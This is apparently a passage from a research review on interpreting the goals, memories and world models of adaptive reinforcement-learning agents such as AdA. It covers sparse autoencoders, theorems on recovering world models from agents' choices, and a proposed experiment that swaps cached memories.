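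The agent is a six-layer transformer trained first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning. Its input includes up to eight earlier moves and their results. With its weights fixed, it often tries one rule first and switches to another if the game rejects the move.

Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the tokens at which the agent chooses an object or a bucket. For a concept such as "bucket 2", they kept every feature whose activation coincided with the concept at least 80 per cent of the time. They measured the percentage of moves to bucket 2 that activated at least one of those features. The average was 100 per cent for the four buckets and 78.5 per cent for the four shapes.

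These figures are less impressive than they look. When at least one of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 per cent of the time on average, because each feature adds its own false alarms. The autoencoder was also trained with an extra loss for predicting the agent's action scores, and the choice of bucket is part of the action, so bucket features were likely to appear whether or not the agent represents a rule.

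One feature is active at the start of an episode when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as we would expect if the agent were testing the second rule. Another feature is active when the agent sends a square to bucket 2, which is consistently right. But each feature combines one shape with one bucket. A feature for the rule itself should be active for all four shapes, and Tan and colleagues describe no such feature. They also worked on saved activations, so they can't say whether the agent uses any of the features.

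The earlier evidence from chess is mixed. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained autoencoders on pairs of positions from a Leela network, one from a strong continuation and one from a weaker continuation. Some hand-picked features seemed to track rook threats or piece safety. But a linear classifier that used all the features to separate the strong lines from the weak ones had a precision of only 58 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent if both kinds were equally common. Lin and colleagues' edit to a newer Leela network is better evidence that sparse features can affect which move the network chooses.

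Another difficulty with training an autoencoder on AdA is that its loss is averaged over all the training activations. Features for walls and floors would therefore reduce the loss a lot, while a feature for a rule that matters in only a handful of tasks would reduce it very little. A researcher could train the autoencoder on many episodes of a few chosen tasks, but choosing them already requires some idea of what the agent represents. Someone also has to work out what each feature stands for, and Tan and colleagues needed labels such as "bucket 2" to do that. Sparse autoencoders could still suggest concepts in AdA that nobody thought to list, which researchers could then test by editing.

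### Goals in the input and plans in the cache

The third assumption is that editing the agent's current state changes whatever controls its behaviour. This is reasonable for the maze agent, which has no memory that could undo an edit. In AdA, and perhaps in the Craftax agent, the cache could restore the old goal or plan after the edit, so a researcher would probably have to edit the cache too.

AdA also violates the fourth assumption, that the goal isn't already in the input. Tasks with hidden rules offer a way around this, because two of them can have the same supplied goal but require different intermediate objects.

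Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a good enough agent's memory has to differ between such tasks. Suppose that the agent reaches the same state with the same goal in two versions of the world, but that the best actions there are different. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the agent's return can fall short of the best possible, $\rho$ the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state, $t_i$ the time it arrives in world $i$, and $\Delta$ the minimum difference in value between the right and wrong actions. Then

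$$\text{TV} \geq 1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the agent's memories are distributed identically in the two worlds and 1 if they never overlap. With $\rho = 1$, $\gamma^{t_i} = 0.9$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.045$, each $\eta_i$ is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. If the agent fell short by five times as much, the formula would give zero and guarantee nothing.

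One example is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has access to its goal, which is either the upper or the lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. On the agent's first visit to the fork, a probe on its activations could not distinguish the two versions. After the agent had entered one arm and come back, the probe's accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent for agents with memory and 50 per cent for an agent without it.

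The theorem's conclusion holds almost automatically for AdA because the agent's cache records what it has observed. The memories from two different histories will differ even if the agent ignores the difference. The theorem shows that the memory must contain the relevant information, but not where it is, whether a linear probe can read it, or whether it takes the form of a rule, a goal or a route. An intervention could begin to answer those questions.

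### What an agent's choices can reveal

The last assumption is access to the weights, which outside researchers don't have for AdA. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to recover a *world model* from an agent's choices alone, provided the agent can pursue many different goals. A world model here is an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

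The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose an action works 70 per cent of the time and the agent will try it ten times. The agent's first move shows whether it is aiming for at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. With $k = 6$, more than six successes is the likelier outcome, at 65 per cent. With $k = 7$, at most seven is likelier, at 62 per cent. A competent agent therefore switches goals as $k$ goes from 6 to 7, and the researcher can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7, without looking at the agent's activations.

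Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent achieves every such goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, the error of the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.11 when $n = 51$ but 0.37 when $n = 5$. The bound is zero when the transition always or never happens. XLand 2.0's production rules always take effect when their conditions are met, so this part of the bound isn't what prevents researchers from applying the theorem to AdA.

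The goals are a bigger problem, because AdA accepts only a single predicate or its negation and so can't be asked to choose between two sequences of subgoals. This corresponds to $n = 1$, where the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the very next step need not contain a world model. AdA's goals usually take many steps, so that result doesn't apply to it either.

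The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, keeps the same dynamics, and lets the agent get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions deterministically. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of its world would have to learn about the rest.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, as long as $\delta$ is below 0.5. His bound needs goals of $2n+1$ subgoals and is

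$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

with $P$ short for $P_{ss'}(a)$. Even for a rule that always works, the last two terms remain. With $\delta = 0.1$ and five subgoals, the most that AdA's longest rule chains could supply, they add up to 0.77, which is nearly useless for a probability.

The theorem can therefore be extended to partial observation, but the extension avoids much of what makes partial observation difficult for an agent. Cifuentes defines success by the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see that it has succeeded. In his proof, the best policy makes one informed choice and then moves at random until the right things happen, which works because it has unlimited time. He notes that the result might not hold if taking longer were penalized. AdA's trials last at most 40 seconds, and it earns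 more reward the sooner it reaches its goal.

Adaptation is harder to include. If we treat the hidden rules as part of the state, as Alver and Precup did with the task's identity, no action leads from a world with one set of rules to a world with another. This violates the assumption, also made by Cifuentes, that every state can be reached from every other. A dead-end rule violates it even within a single trial.

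A researcher could instead wait until the agent has learned a task, make many copies of it with the same memory, and give each copy a different goal. Because the rules are fixed within a task, the copies' choices would reveal a model that depends on the agent's memory. Comparing the models from before and after the first trial would show what the agent had learned. This would require an agent trained to accept compound goals and to cope with a new goal partway through an episode.

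No real agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any imperfect deterministic agent that considers only the current state, some sufficiently long goal pushes the failure rate above any chosen limit short of 1. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it, with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

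For $P = 0.5$, $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 under the original bound. However, their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so the researcher must already know how the environment works. It also assumes that the agent can fully observe the environment.

The method may be more robust than the proofs suggest. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed some goals completely. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. But those agents could see which of the 20 states they were in, whereas AdA sees a much larger 3D world only in first person.

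Even a perfectly recovered world model would not reveal a goal or a plan. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The method also assumes that the agent's choices are attempts to achieve the goal it was given. If AdA goes to the black cube because it prefers black cubes, a researcher using the method could mistake that preference for a belief about how the world works.

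### A proposed test: swapping memories

Researchers can avoid the problem of access by studying an open substitute. The experiment proposed below would use a small Transformer-XL trained by reinforcement learning in XLand-MiniGrid, where researchers can write their own tasks. During training, the agent would see the goal but not the rules, and would have several trials at each task.

Two test tasks would share the goal "red circle next to green circle". In both, the room contains a green circle, a blue pyramid, a purple square and a yellow circle, but no red circle. In task A, putting the pyramid next to the square turns them into a red circle, while putting it next to the yellow circle produces something useless. Task B swaps these two outcomes.

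In the first trial, a script controls the agent's body and puts the pyramid next to the square in both tasks. A red circle appears in task A and a useless object in task B. The script then keeps the agent still until the trial ends. Neither run earns any reward, so the agent can't succeed later just by repeating what was rewarded. In a 9×9 room, Nikulin and colleagues' default limit would be 243 steps per trial, so a 300-step cache would still hold the whole first trial when the second begins.

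The second trial starts with the objects in new places, which are the same for both tasks, and the agent takes control. If it has learned from the first trial, it should take the pyramid to the square in task A and to the yellow circle in task B. The experiment can go ahead only if the agent usually does this.

The researcher now copies cached memory from the run in task A into the run in task B. Copying part of the memory is more informative than copying all of it, because the rest still contains what happened in task B. A complete swap is useful mainly for checking the code. The two runs look identical at this point, so an agent with all of task A's memory has to behave as it would in task A, apart from any randomness in its choices. This is equivalent to secretly changing the rule between trials.

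| Copied from A into B | What it would mean if the agent now took the pyramid to the square |
|---|---|
| The first layer's cache, which holds the recorded observations | The agent works out what to do from the record when it acts |
| The higher layers' caches | The agent relies on something it computed and stored earlier |
| All layers, but only for the few timesteps around the change | The agent goes back to the moment when the rule took effect |
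| All layers, but only for the timesteps after the change | The agent has copied the information into later memories |

The size of the effect could be measured by

$$S = \frac{p_{\text{swap}} - p_B}{p_A - p_B}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the agent takes the pyramid to the square first, with task A's memory, task B's memory or a mixture. If $p_A$ were 0.9, $p_B$ 0.1 and $p_{\text{swap}}$ 0.7, the swap would have 75 per cent of the full effect. If no partial swap worked on its own, the information would probably be spread across layers and timesteps, and it would be wrong to say that the agent stores it in any one of them.

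To control for damage from the intervention, the researcher would change the same cached vectors by the same amount in random directions, and also copy in memory from another run of task B. Neither change should send the agent to the square.

Probes need different controls. A probe on the current observation can only perform at chance when the second trial begins, because the observation is the same in both tasks. A probe on the recorded observations could be perfect, since they show whether the red circle appeared, and a probe on an untrained network's cache might be too. It is therefore more useful to compare the probes on runs where the trained agent chooses the wrong object. If a probe on its activations predicts those mistakes and the other probes don't, it is decoding something closer to the agent's intention than to the correct answer.

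The probe should also predict the choice well before the agent acts on it. If the agent learned with Muesli, which trains it to predict its next four actions, the objects should be far enough apart that it chooses at least ten steps before reaching one. Training with PPO, which Nikulin and colleagues used for their agents, would avoid this problem but make the agent less like AdA.

A successful swap could have changed either a belief about the rule or an intermediate goal of taking the pyramid to the square. To tell which, the researcher could change the supplied goal at the start of the second trial to "purple square next to green circle". An agent that only believes that the pyramid and square make a red circle should keep them apart, because it now needs the square. If task A's memory still makes the agent bring the pyramid to the square, the memory holds something more like a goal or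 a habit. The agent's training would have to include goals that change between trials. Otherwise, a failure to keep the objects apart might only mean that the new goal confused the agent.

With task A's memory, the agent in task B puts the pyramid next to the square and gets a useless object. The third trial would help show whether it can learn from this. If it goes to the yellow circle, it has revised the information that the swap put in its memory. If it keeps returning to the square, the edit has probably changed its behaviour in a way that experience cannot easily undo.
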